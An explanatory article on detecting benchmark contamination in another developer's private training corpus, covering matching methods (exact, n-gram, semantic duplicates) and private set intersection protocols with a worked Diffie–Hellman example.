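# Checking benchmarks against another developer's training data in private: the matching methods and what they leak

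## The problem: a benchmark and a training corpus that neither owner will show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each question or task, together with its answer if it has one, is an evaluation item. A model's training corpus is all the text it is trained on, both in pretraining, the long first stage on bulk text, and in the shorter fine-tuning stages that follow. Benchmark contamination is the presence of evaluation items, or close equivalents, in that corpus. As with a school exam, the score means little if the model has seen the questions beforehand. Contamination can happen because developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it copied from the same web on which benchmarks circulate.

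In *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) suggest that a few percentage points on a popular benchmark could be worth dozens of millions of dollars to a company raising funds. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI says it dropped that programming benchmark, which it had published in August 2024, because of faulty tests and contamination. The discussion of contamination covers OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

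A developer can protect a benchmark from contamination by never publishing it. But other developers then cannot easily check their training data for contamination, because they cannot search it for items they have never seen.

### How much contamination inflates a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained small language models, of 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Scores stayed near those of the clean models with up to ten copies, then jumped to the maximum at about a hundred. The advantage disappeared entirely when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had memorized solutions without learning mathematics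 that carried over.

The MATH test set runs to about 1.4 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and the largest of these models was trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so a hundred copies make up 2 percent of its training text. Accidental contamination would normally be a much smaller share of a commercial corpus, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text diluted the effect. But they also found that the benefit grew with model size. Even with a single copy in the data, almost every model predicted the test solutions better than a clean model could with unlimited computing power, according to the fitted curves. These experiments can't show how many points a frontier model, thousands of times larger, would gain from one copy.

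Developers who have checked their own large models for contamination mostly report small effects. According to Ravaut and colleagues, the GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 teams found little difference between scores on items that overlapped with the pretraining data and scores on items that did not; the Llama 3 team concluded that contamination had affected two benchmarks. So a match between an evaluation item and a training text is a reason to distrust a score, but it isn't enough to work out how many points to subtract.

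### What each developer wants to know and to hide

Suppose developer A has 1,000 unpublished evaluation items, and developer B has a training corpus of a trillion tokens, made up of a billion documents averaging 1,000 tokens each. A wants to know whether the corpus contains any of its items or close equivalents, because without knowing this, it would be hard to interpret a high score by B's model. B may well want to know too, either to defend the score or to remove the matching text before the next training run.

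If A sent B the items and asked whether they were in B's training data, A would be giving them to the organization whose training data it is worried about. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about ordinary testing. An evaluator who queries a proprietary model through its owner's interface gives the owner every item in plain text. Even if the owner promises or signs a contract not to log the items, the evaluator must still trust that none of them end up in a later training run. Items that test for dangerous capabilities may also be sensitive in their own right.

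B could instead open its corpus to A. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the reasons developers refuse: the expense of assembling the data, trade secrets, copyright, the privacy of people the texts describe, and in some cases the risk of revealing that they knowingly trained on illegally collected material. The paper suggests that developers might publish a corpus's makeup and sources instead of its text. But if A is a competitor, the sources and the proportions in which B mixes them may be what B most wants to keep secret. If B licensed some of the text, the license may also not allow B to share it.

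Developers usually keep their training data secret. In October 2024, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues reviewed ten leading models for *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) and found that none of the developers had disclosed their training corpus. The position paper *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) asks developers who publish results on public test sets to release their training data or at least publish overlap figures. Several developers have partly met the second, more modest request. Publishing overlap figures doesn't help A, however, because B can compute overlap only with test items it has.

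### Why not test the model instead

A could instead test B's model for signs that it trained on the benchmark items, which has the great advantage of requiring no access to B's corpus. A model that has trained on an item may assign suspiciously high probability to its wording, complete it from its first half, or do much worse on a reworded version of the question.

Each of them also relies on an assumption about how models treat text they were trained on. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, sorted these assumptions into eight kinds, and concluded that six of the eight can fail. They also ran their own tests, mostly on 1,000 texts that a model had trained on and 1,000 from the same source that it had not. They scored each test by its AUC, the percentage chance that it ranks a randomly chosen text from the training data above one the model hadn't seen. Guessing would score 50. The average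 scores they report on pretraining data are between 49 and 53. Scores on fine-tuning data varied widely, and one test reached 99.4 on one medical dataset. The tests are therefore weakest on pretraining text, which would make up nearly all of B's trillion tokens.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that pool weak clues over a whole benchmark to reach a more reliable verdict. It ran them on 25 models and scored the verdicts where the model's training data was known. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60 percent (the first version of the paper counted 199), and each made different kinds of errors.

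LLM Dataset Inference compares a model's behavior on the suspect items with its behavior on similar items that were certainly not in its training data. It did best of the three methods in a controlled trial with 2,000 documents per dataset, but it mistakes other differences between the two sets for signs of training. It wrongly flagged the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had used neither. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small model to write imitations of the suspect items, so the auditor doesn't have to find unseen ones. When the small model was trained on only 2,000 documents, its imitations were easy to tell from real text and 12 of 32 verdicts were correct, compared with 23 of 32 when it had nearly the full datasets. CoDeC places another item from the same dataset before each item and checks whether the model's confidence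 drops, which suggests that the model has already seen the dataset. It gave almost the same score to the portions of a dataset that a model had trained on and to the portions held back. A has 1,000 items, half the number in the controlled trial, and to use LLM Dataset Inference it would also need a second set of unseen items of the same style and difficulty.

When such a test finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the test may have been too weak to tell. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how weak. Let *m* be the number of items tested. Let *e* be the gap between the average test score of familiar items and that of unfamiliar ones, in standard deviations of the unfamiliar ones. For a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and catches real contamination 80 percent of the time, the smallest contaminated fraction of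 the benchmark that it can detect is roughly

2.49 / (*e* × √*m*).

With A's 1,000 items and an *e* of 1, that is 8 percent of the benchmark, or about 80 items. With an *e* of 0.1, it is 79 percent. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an *e* of 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 53, which is near the top of the range of averages that Fu and colleagues report for pretraining data. The formula is a first approximation. Sample sizes that Shihab and colleagues derived from it were too small in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. But even if these figures are right only to an order of magnitude, B could have trained on several hundred of A's items and A's test might well detect nothing.

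Comparing the data directly has no such threshold, since one copied item in a trillion tokens is still there to find. Zarzecki and colleagues similarly argue that openness about the origin of training data remains the most reliable basis for claims about a benchmark's integrity. But a data comparison depends on B bringing its real corpus, and it can miss semantic duplicates, which state the same problem in different words. According to *soft contamination*, these are hard to detect and can arise when someone independently reinvents a problem.

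Searches of preprints, the web and the news up to early December 2026 found no published case of two frontier developers privately checking one's benchmark against the other's training data. Developers may have done so without disclosing it. The closest published work is a Google DeepMind pilot announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The pilot ran a hidden benchmark against a hidden model inside a secure enclave, a processor mode that keeps data encrypted in memory, but it did not involve the model's training corpus.

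### The trusted referee

Cryptographers usually define what a private comparison should achieve by imagining a referee whom both sides trust completely. A gives the referee its 1,000 items, and B gives the referee its corpus. The referee compares them in private, announces the result they agreed to reveal, and forgets everything else. No such referee exists, so A and B must follow a protocol for exchanging messages instead. The protocol is secure if neither side can use it to learn or do anything that would have been impossible with the referee.

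Leakage is anything that a party, or a server working for one, learns beyond the agreed answer. For example, A might learn from the messages that B's corpus contains a lot of chemistry, or B might get a hint that most of A's items concern computer security, even without reading any of them.

The referee is a demanding standard, but it leaves two gaps. First, the answer itself may reveal private information. Two colleagues who learn only the average of their salaries can each work out what the other earns, and no protocol can prevent that. Second, the referee accepts whatever inputs it is given. B could leave out the part of its corpus that it worries about, and A could add passages from a newspaper archive to its evaluation items to find out whether B had trained on them. Neither trick counts as leakage, because both would work equally well with a real referee.

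So A and B have to choose the answer carefully. The smallest useful answer is a yes or no, for instance to whether more than ten items have a match, which carries one bit of information. A count of matching items can take 1,001 values, about ten bits, and lets A judge how far to discount a score but not which items to replace. A list of the matching items can carry up to 1,000 bits, one for each item, and is the only one of these answers that lets A repair the benchmark. It also discloses the most about B. If the matches all come from one collection of exam problems, for example, A has a good idea of what B acquired. If B receives the list, B learns which texts in its corpus resemble A's test, and could delete them or train on them more heavily.

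How much protection the two owners need also depends on how each expects the other to behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from every message. A cheating party, which cryptographers call malicious, departs from the protocol whenever that helps. Protection against a cheating party is the stronger guarantee and usually takes more computation. Some protocols are designed for an intermediate case, a party that will cheat only if it is unlikely to get caught, which may describe a large company with a reputation to lose.

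Without the referee, the two sides must exchange something derived from their texts, and the published methods use a few basic tools. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short digest. Identical texts give identical digests, and with an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single letter gives an unrelated digest. Nobody can work backwards from a digest to the text, but anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and compare. Encryption scrambles a text so that only the holder of a key can restore it. Good ordinary encryption also hides any resemblance between two texts, which makes it useless for comparing them.

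An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get nearby lists. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Embeddings can show a resemblance between two differently worded versions of a problem, even when hashes of the full texts would show none. But they involve no key, and they are designed to preserve meaning, which A and B are trying to hide from each other.

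## What has to be matched: identical text, shared phrases and the same problem in other words

Before A and B compare anything in private, they have to agree on what counts as a match. A protocol that matches only identical text will miss every paraphrase. Developers who screen their own data mostly look for identical text or shared phrases. A few also look for the same problem in different words, which is much harder to recognize without reading both texts.

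### Identical text

An exact duplicate is a training text that contains an evaluation item word for word, apart from formatting. One question in ARC-Easy, a public benchmark of school science questions, asks for the best unit to express the distance between the Milky Way and other galaxies. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this question appears in DCLM-baseline, a large open corpus of web text, with the same wording and four options. The only difference is that the options start with "A." in the benchmark and "(A)" on the web page.

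A person would call these two texts identical, but their cryptographic hashes would be completely different. Developers therefore often normalize texts before comparing them, for example by lowercasing them and removing punctuation. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which presents a model for formal theorem proving, also replaced the names of theorems. For problems in ordinary language, it required the complete statement to match and to contain at least 12 content tokens, since very short statements can coincide by chance. It found 29 of its 2,137 evaluation problems in the training data. It left approximate matches for people to review, but A and B could not do such a review without showing each other the texts.

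Exact copies can slip past developers who screen their data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They found at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers had mainly screened the data for midtraining, an earlier stage. The developers have since fixed the error. A private comparison would also miss copies in any training stage whose data B left out.

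### Shared phrases

Web pages often quote only part of an item or change a word or two, so most developers look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The best-known rule, from the GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), flags an item if it shares a run of 13 words with the training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead searched for three random 50-character strings from each item (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, 2024).

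Whether such rules catch a copy can depend on details as small as capitalization. A question in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, starts with "The difference between dc and ac in electric circuits" and breaks off at "charges flow", leaving the model to choose the ending. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the same sentence in an open corpus, with "DC" and "AC" in capitals and the right ending attached. In lowercase, the two texts share a run of 15 words, so the 13-gram rule flags the item. A case-sensitive search for 50-character strings misses it, because the capitals break the shared text into pieces shorter than 50 characters.

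Developers still disagree about how long the matching run should be. *Tmax* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, uses 13 tokens, while *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, uses 8. Anthropic used 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Spiesberger and colleagues. Other teams require a large part of the item to match. Google's PaLM team, for instance, set the threshold at 70 percent of an item's n-grams.

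Some tools save time by looking up only every few n-grams, and this can leave gaps. *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic-centered model, gives the condition for avoiding them. A shared run of *l* tokens contains *l* − *n* + 1 n-grams, so a search that tests one n-gram every *m* tokens is certain to hit the run only if

*m* ≤ *l* − *n* + 1.

With 8-grams and a shortest item of 10 tokens, *m* can be at most 3. At the tool's default of *m* = 10, the search could have missed 7.61 percent of the evaluation entries. Two developers using a private protocol would have more reason to skip n-grams, because each lookup takes more computing resources.

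Singh and colleagues tested which matching rule best identifies the items that give a model an undue advantage. For each rule, they compared a model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the items the rule marked as clean, and took a larger gap as the sign of a better rule. Across 13 benchmarks and seven models, rules missed contamination that mattered if they required matches longer than 8 tokens or ignored phrases that occurred only once in the corpus. The best measure overall was the share of an item covered by its longest single match, because when every match counts, stock phrases from unrelated documents can add up to a high figure.

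They conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination, probably because their rules missed contaminated items. That would help explain the small effects reported for GPT-3 and PaLM. But this kind of comparison can't prove that contamination raises scores, since the items that circulate most widely may also be the easiest. A model can even score lower on the matched items. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the 50-character rule flagged 35 percent of 40 quantitative questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. GPT-4 scored 71 percent on the flagged questions and 88 percent on the rest.

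### What searches of open corpora find

Outsiders can't search B's corpus, but searching open ones gives some idea of what a phrase-level check would find. Xu and colleagues built an index of 46 terabytes of web text in which anyone can count how often a string occurs. Building it took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and the index takes up 44 percent as much space as the text. They then cut each evaluation item into 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and called the item dirty if at least 80 percent of the strings occurred somewhere in a corpus.

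In DCLM-baseline, 27.7 percent of the sampled MMLU questions and 40.1 percent of the passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, were dirty. A language model then sorted the dirty items. In about 85 percent, the correct answer appeared with the question, and in 11 percent only the question appeared. About 1 percent were accidental matches of very short questions, such as one asking where you buy vegetables.

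Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* repeats the check on newer releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, went from 0.7 percent dirty in one 2025 crawl to 74.2 percent in the next one listed, then to 7.3 percent in the one after. So even if B disclosed that it trained on Common Crawl, A could not work out the overlap without also knowing which crawls B used and how it filtered them. These benchmarks are all public, though, and far fewer of A's unpublished items should turn up word for word.

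### The same problem in other words

Changing two numbers in a problem can be enough to make an n-gram rule miss it. One problem in the MATH benchmark begins "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11" and asks for the larger number. Yoneda and colleagues found the same problem in an open corpus with 139 and 19 instead, followed by its solution. The two texts share no run longer than six words.

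Their search tool finds this pair because it lets a word match other words with similar embeddings. An exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. This soft search flagged 36 more, and the researchers found 29 of those to be genuine when they read them. Searching 1.4 trillion tokens usually takes less than 0.3 seconds, but the tool works word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

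A semantic duplicate can differ even more from the evaluation item. It is a training text in different words, and learning to solve it is enough to solve the evaluation item. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that checks whether two lists have any element in common. Spiesberger and colleagues found a request in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data to list all the elements that two lists share. Anyone who can list the shared elements can check whether there are any, but no n-gram rule would match the two texts.

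To find such pairs, they took a 1 percent sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, together about 260 GB of text. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight H100 processors. At that rate, embedding B's trillion tokens, or roughly 5 terabytes, would take the same processors five or six weeks, a small amount of computing for a company that trains frontier models. For each evaluation item, the researchers selected the training texts with the highest cosine similarity, up to 100 from each of five datasets. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether each pair was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger model to recheck the pairs Gemini flagged.

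Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among these candidates, as did 75.9 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. But the most similar text was a duplicate for only 28.4 percent of CodeForces problems, so a private method that returned only the nearest match would fail to find a duplicate for most of the CodeForces problems that have one.

The researchers checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. It recognized at least 96 percent of the pairs stating the same task. When the training text contained a broader problem that included the evaluation item, the judge missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 percent of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

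Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge's misses outnumbered its false matches and because they searched only part of the corpus. The false matches may not be harmless for MBPP, where a 5 percent error rate over 100 candidates would give nearly every problem at least one. Still, the second model should have removed many of them, and about 40 percent of the sampled MBPP candidates counted as duplicates, far more than such errors could produce.

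Cosine similarity alone could not have replaced the judge. Among the candidates, almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. If A and B counted every pair above 0.8 as a match, 15 to 40 percent of their matches would be wrong, and they would miss the duplicates with lower similarity. A private comparison of embeddings can therefore produce a list of candidates, but a person or a model still has to read both texts to confirm them.

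Spiesberger and colleagues also ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method would have removed. MinHash, in the fifth row, estimates how much two texts overlap by comparing short digests of them.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, full pipeline | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, 50-character match | 6.52 | 0.27 |
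| GPT-3, 13-gram overlap | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3, full pipeline | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| MinHash plus 13-gram containment | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21 |
| Code embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | not run | 0.20 |
| All combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single method removed more than about 6.5 percent. The test may slightly understate what the phrase rules can catch, because the Olmo team had already deleted the matches that its own screening caught. But any such rule would still miss most of the pairs. In 63.2 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9 percent of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differ and only the algorithm is the same. Ordinary paraphrases make up 9.9 and 19.3 percent, respectively. Embedding methods can also miss most pairs, as the code-embedding method in the table caught one MBPP pair in 500.

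Few developers describe checking for matches in meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases and found that only Gemini 2.5's mentions such a check, without details. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which was not among the nine, describes searching the fine-tuning data with embeddings as well as n-grams. Without a check for meaning, contamination can be hard to notice. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased derivatives of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, got into the data for one stage of training. The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout that stage and saw no suspicious jump.

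### How much semantic duplicates raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both halves. They used language models to generate the semantic duplicates and Claude Opus 4.5 to write out the reasoning for the answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on texts that were similar to the items but not duplicates. They tested it on a related control benchmark to see whether it had improved at that kind of task in general.

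The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Seen" is the half whose duplicates were in the training data. Ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates or choosing the similar texts.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen | Similar texts | Control, before → after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 65.3–68.6 | TrueDetective, 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
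| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 22.9 | ARC-Challenge, 50.1 → 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 | HumanEval, 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact ones, and the score rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark. Similar texts had almost no effect, so the topic alone does not explain the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on the whole benchmark but not on related ones. The evidence that it does not improve on related benchmarks is weak, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on one of them, TrueDetective, and would have had trouble showing any improvement there.

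Results differed on the other two benchmarks. Training on semantic duplicates barely improved scores on ZebraLogic and sometimes lowered them, though the model had already trained on about half of that benchmark. On MBPP, it raised scores on both halves, but it also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, by almost 12 points. The gains therefore look more like general improvement at programming than learning specific to MBPP.

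If a private comparison gave A a list of matching items, A could delete them from the benchmark, but given the MuSR result, the scores on the remaining items might be just as inflated.

A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. The researchers estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given item. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items, so duplicates made up 5 percent of the training data in total. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen items than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

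Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, by contrast, gained nothing on reworded problems. But those models had trained from scratch on exact copies, while Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned much larger ones on varied duplicates with worked reasoning. Neither experiment shows how a few semantic duplicates in the pretraining data would affect a frontier model.

### Duplicates that nobody copied

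Many semantic duplicates were probably written independently of the benchmark. One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and one of its duplicates in the Olmo 3 data is a three-line function in another programming language. Its author may never have heard of MBPP. Researchers disagree about whether to call such duplicates contamination.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy, distinguishes types of exposure by whether holding the benchmark out of the training data would have prevented them. Doing so would have prevented exposure to a paraphrase or translation of an item, which the taxonomy classes as direct contamination, but not to the sphere function. The taxonomy has further categories for new items whose source material or underlying pattern is already in the training data, and it treats the case of a shared pattern as a flaw in what the benchmark measures.

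The argument for counting independent duplicates is that they can distort a score as much as copies do. Singh and colleagues ask whether the model has an undue advantage, and the answer does not depend on where a text came from. The problem also affects benchmarks valued for their novelty. Leech says in *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data* that at least 3 of the 15 questions in AIME 2025, a math competition for high school students, had close variants online when the students sat the exam. A model that had learned from those variants could get the questions right without being able to solve new problems of the same difficulty.

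One argument against counting semantic duplicates as matches is that models are supposed to learn from similar problems. A corpus with no semantic duplicates of MBPP would have to leave out much of the world's beginner code. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection, that developers may want to cover every common task in training and that the resulting models may be useful even if they generalize poorly. They accept this as a legitimate goal but want developers to be open about it, and they doubt that interpolating between familiar problems is always as good as being able to solve unfamiliar ones.

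Whether independently written duplicates matter to A depends on the purpose of the comparison. If A suspects that its items have leaked, these duplicates are false alarms and could lead to an unfair accusation. They matter as much as copies, however, when A wants to know whether B's model can solve unfamiliar problems. Because A has never published its items, a long verbatim match would suggest a leak or a common source, whereas most semantic duplicates would probably be coincidences. A and B would therefore do better to count verbatim matches and semantic duplicates separately.

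## Private set intersection: finding identical text

The most obvious way for A and B to compare their texts without showing them is to hash every text and exchange the digests. A could then look for its own digests in B's list. But each side could also guess at a text the other holds, hash the guess, and check whether the digest is in the other's list.

Evaluation items can be easy to guess once someone knows roughly what they look like. Suppose one of A's items gives the sum and the difference of two numbers and asks for the larger one, like the MATH problem in the previous section. If B guesses the wording and both numbers are below 1,000, there are fewer than a million versions to try, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. B's list would be even more exposed. A could hash every article in a newspaper archive and find out which ones B had trained on, and B would never notice,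 because A would need nothing more from B. Adding random characters to each text before hashing, as websites do with passwords, would not help, because A and B would have to add the same characters for their digests to match, so both could still guess.

Private set intersection (PSI) is a protocol that lets two parties learn which elements their sets share and, ideally, nothing else except the set sizes. It still compares hashes, but masks them with secret keys so that neither party can test a guess alone.

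### The Diffie–Hellman protocol

The classic PSI protocol uses the same arithmetic as the key exchange Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order, so two parties can each apply a secret exponent and arrive at the same value. They work modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder from dividing by that prime after each step.

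Real primes have hundreds of digits, but 23 is enough to show the steps. Suppose A has two items that hash to 2 and 3, and B has two texts that hash to 3 and 4. Both hold the text that hashes to 3.

1. A picks the secret exponent 3, and B picks 5.
2. A raises its hashes to the power 3 and sends B the results, 8 and 4. (3³ is 27, which leaves a remainder of 4.)
3. B raises these numbers to the power 5 and sends back 16 and 12, in the same order.
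4. B also raises its own hashes to the power 5 and sends A the results, 13 and 12.
5. A raises B's numbers to the power 3 and gets 12 and 3.

Raised to both exponents, A's items are 16 and 12, and B's texts are 12 and 3. Only 12 is in both lists, so A knows that its second item is in B's set. The 12 that B sends in step 4 is a coincidence caused by the small numbers, and it doesn't affect the result because A compares only values that have been raised to both exponents.

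With a prime as small as 23, B could try every possible exponent and then test guesses about A's items. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent on an ordinary computer if the prime is large enough. Modern versions usually replace the prime with an elliptic curve, which gives the same protection with values of only about 32 bytes.

In this example, A learns which of its items matches and that B has two texts, while B learns only that A has two items. A can then tell B the result, but the basic protocol doesn't stop A from lying about it. The protocol protects the texts from an honest-but-curious party. It doesn't check whether either party entered its real data, a problem covered in a later section.

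If B shuffles A's values before returning them in step 3, A learns only how many of its items match, not which ones. Falzon and Tang's *Learning from Functionality Outputs* describes how Google uses a Diffie–Hellman protocol of this kind to measure advertising. An advertiser holds a list of customers and what they spent, and Google holds a list of people who clicked on an ad. The advertiser learns how many people are on both lists and how much they spent in total.

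### Oblivious pseudorandom functions

B can also prepare its side of the comparison in advance. A pseudorandom function turns a text and a secret key into a tag that looks random to anyone without the key. An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) is a protocol that gives A the tags of its texts under B's key. B sees neither the texts nor their tags, and A doesn't learn the key.

The toy example contains one. When B returns 16 and 12, A can remove its own exponent by raising them to the power 4, which undoes the power 3 for these numbers. A gets 9 and 13, the values B would get by raising A's hashes, 2 and 3, to the power 5. These are the tags of A's items under B's key. The tags of B's texts are 13 and 12, so the shared text is the one with tag 13.

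B's tags don't depend on A's items, so B can compute them once and reuse them for other benchmarks. More importantly, A can no longer test guesses in secret, because it needs B's help to tag each one, even if it has B's whole list of tags. B can refuse to help after, say, the first thousand guesses. B must also keep its key safe, because anyone with both the key and the list could test guesses as freely as with ordinary hashes.

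### What one changed word does

PSI treats two elements as either identical or unrelated. If A changed "electric circuits" to "electrical circuits" in one of its items, the protocol would report no match, just as it would for two texts on different subjects. Normalizing the texts first removes differences in capitalization and punctuation, but not differences in wording.

Whole-item matching also works poorly on pretraining data, because an item on the web is usually part of a longer page, and A can't detect the item from the hash of the whole page. It works mainly on fine-tuning data, where each problem tends to be a separate example. It could probably have found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data if both sides had first put them in the same format.

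For the rest of the corpus, A and B can compare n-grams, as developers do when they screen their own data. An item of 100 tokens contains 100 − 13 + 1 = 88 overlapping windows of 13 tokens. One changed token affects at most 13 of them, so at least 75 still match. But if someone changes every thirteenth token, every window contains a change and PSI finds no matches. To find such texts, the protocol would have to accept approximate matches, as the methods in the next two sections do.

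### The cost of a trillion windows

Each of B's billion documents contains about 988 windows of 13 tokens, so the corpus has about a trillion windows. At 32 bytes each, their tags take up 32 terabytes, more than six times the size of the text. B needs to tag repeated windows only once, which would reduce this somewhat. If A's 1,000 items average 100 tokens, A has 88,000 windows, and their tags take up less than 3 megabytes.

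These amounts are large but manageable. One processor core can plausibly tag 20,000 windows a second using elliptic-curve arithmetic. At that speed, B's windows would take about 580 days to tag on one core, or 14 hours on a thousand. Tagging A's windows would take a few seconds. Sending 32 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about seven hours.

Unbalanced PSI compares a small set with a much larger one. *Private Set Intersection for Unequal Set Sizes with Mobile Applications* adapts four existing protocols to this case by splitting each into two phases. Traffic in the setup phase grows with the larger set, while traffic in the online phase, when the comparison takes place, grows only with the smaller one. In recent tests, the online phase needed about half a second and well under a megabyte of traffic to check 4,096 elements against 268 million over a 100-megabit connection.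 B's set of a trillion windows is almost 4,000 times larger than the larger set in those tests.

Instead of sending A the full list of tags, B can use homomorphic encryption to compute on A's encrypted items and return an encrypted answer that only A can read. Traffic then grows more slowly than B's set, but B must do more computation for each check. Security Boulevard's *Recurrent Private Set Intersection for Unbalanced Databases with Cuckoo Hashing* (2026) presents such a protocol for jobs like checking each incoming email against a large blocklist. A comparison took 20 milliseconds on a 10-gigabit network and 240 milliseconds on a 100-megabit one.

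Revealing only a count, or some other function of the matches, is harder when one set is much larger than the other. Mahdavi, Lukas and colleagues (2023) write that earlier protocols for this case either took too much computation or required traffic on the order of the larger set's size. They designed their protocol, *PEPSI*, to be practical for such sets.

PSI can also be fast when it protects against cheating. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) presents a protocol that compares the sets of ten parties, with about a million elements each, in 8.8 seconds and with 1,140 megabytes of traffic. It is designed to stay secure even if eight of the ten parties cheat together. An earlier protocol took 203 seconds for the same task. But multi-party PSI usually finds only the elements that all the parties share, so A couldn't use it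 to learn which of nine other developers had trained on its items.

### Finding duplicates across organizations

The closest published use of PSI on language-model text is to find duplicates in data held by several organizations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models* (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, 2024; published at NDSS 2025) introduces EP-MPD, a protocol for federated learning, in which several parties train one model together without pooling their data. If ten parties hold the same text, the model trains on it ten times. EP-MPD finds such texts and deletes all copies but one.

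Comparing 256 parties two at a time would take 32,640 runs of an ordinary protocol. EP-MPD compares them in pairs, then in groups of four, then eight, and so on, for a total of 255 group comparisons. After each comparison, one side deletes the texts it shares with the other. A secure enclave helps with the matching but does not receive readable text, because researchers have shown that such enclaves can leak. Abadi and colleagues assume only that the enclave follows the protocol and does not collude with any of the parties.

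The protocol has two versions, and the faster one leaks more. In the faster version, each party shares a secret key with every party it is compared with, and encrypts its texts once under each key. The enclave looks for encrypted texts that appear more than once and returns them to their owners. It can't read them, but it learns how many texts each pair of parties has in common. In the slower version, the enclave holds the key of an OPRF and helps every party tag its texts. The parties then exchange tags and find the matches themselves, so the enclave learns only how many texts each party has.

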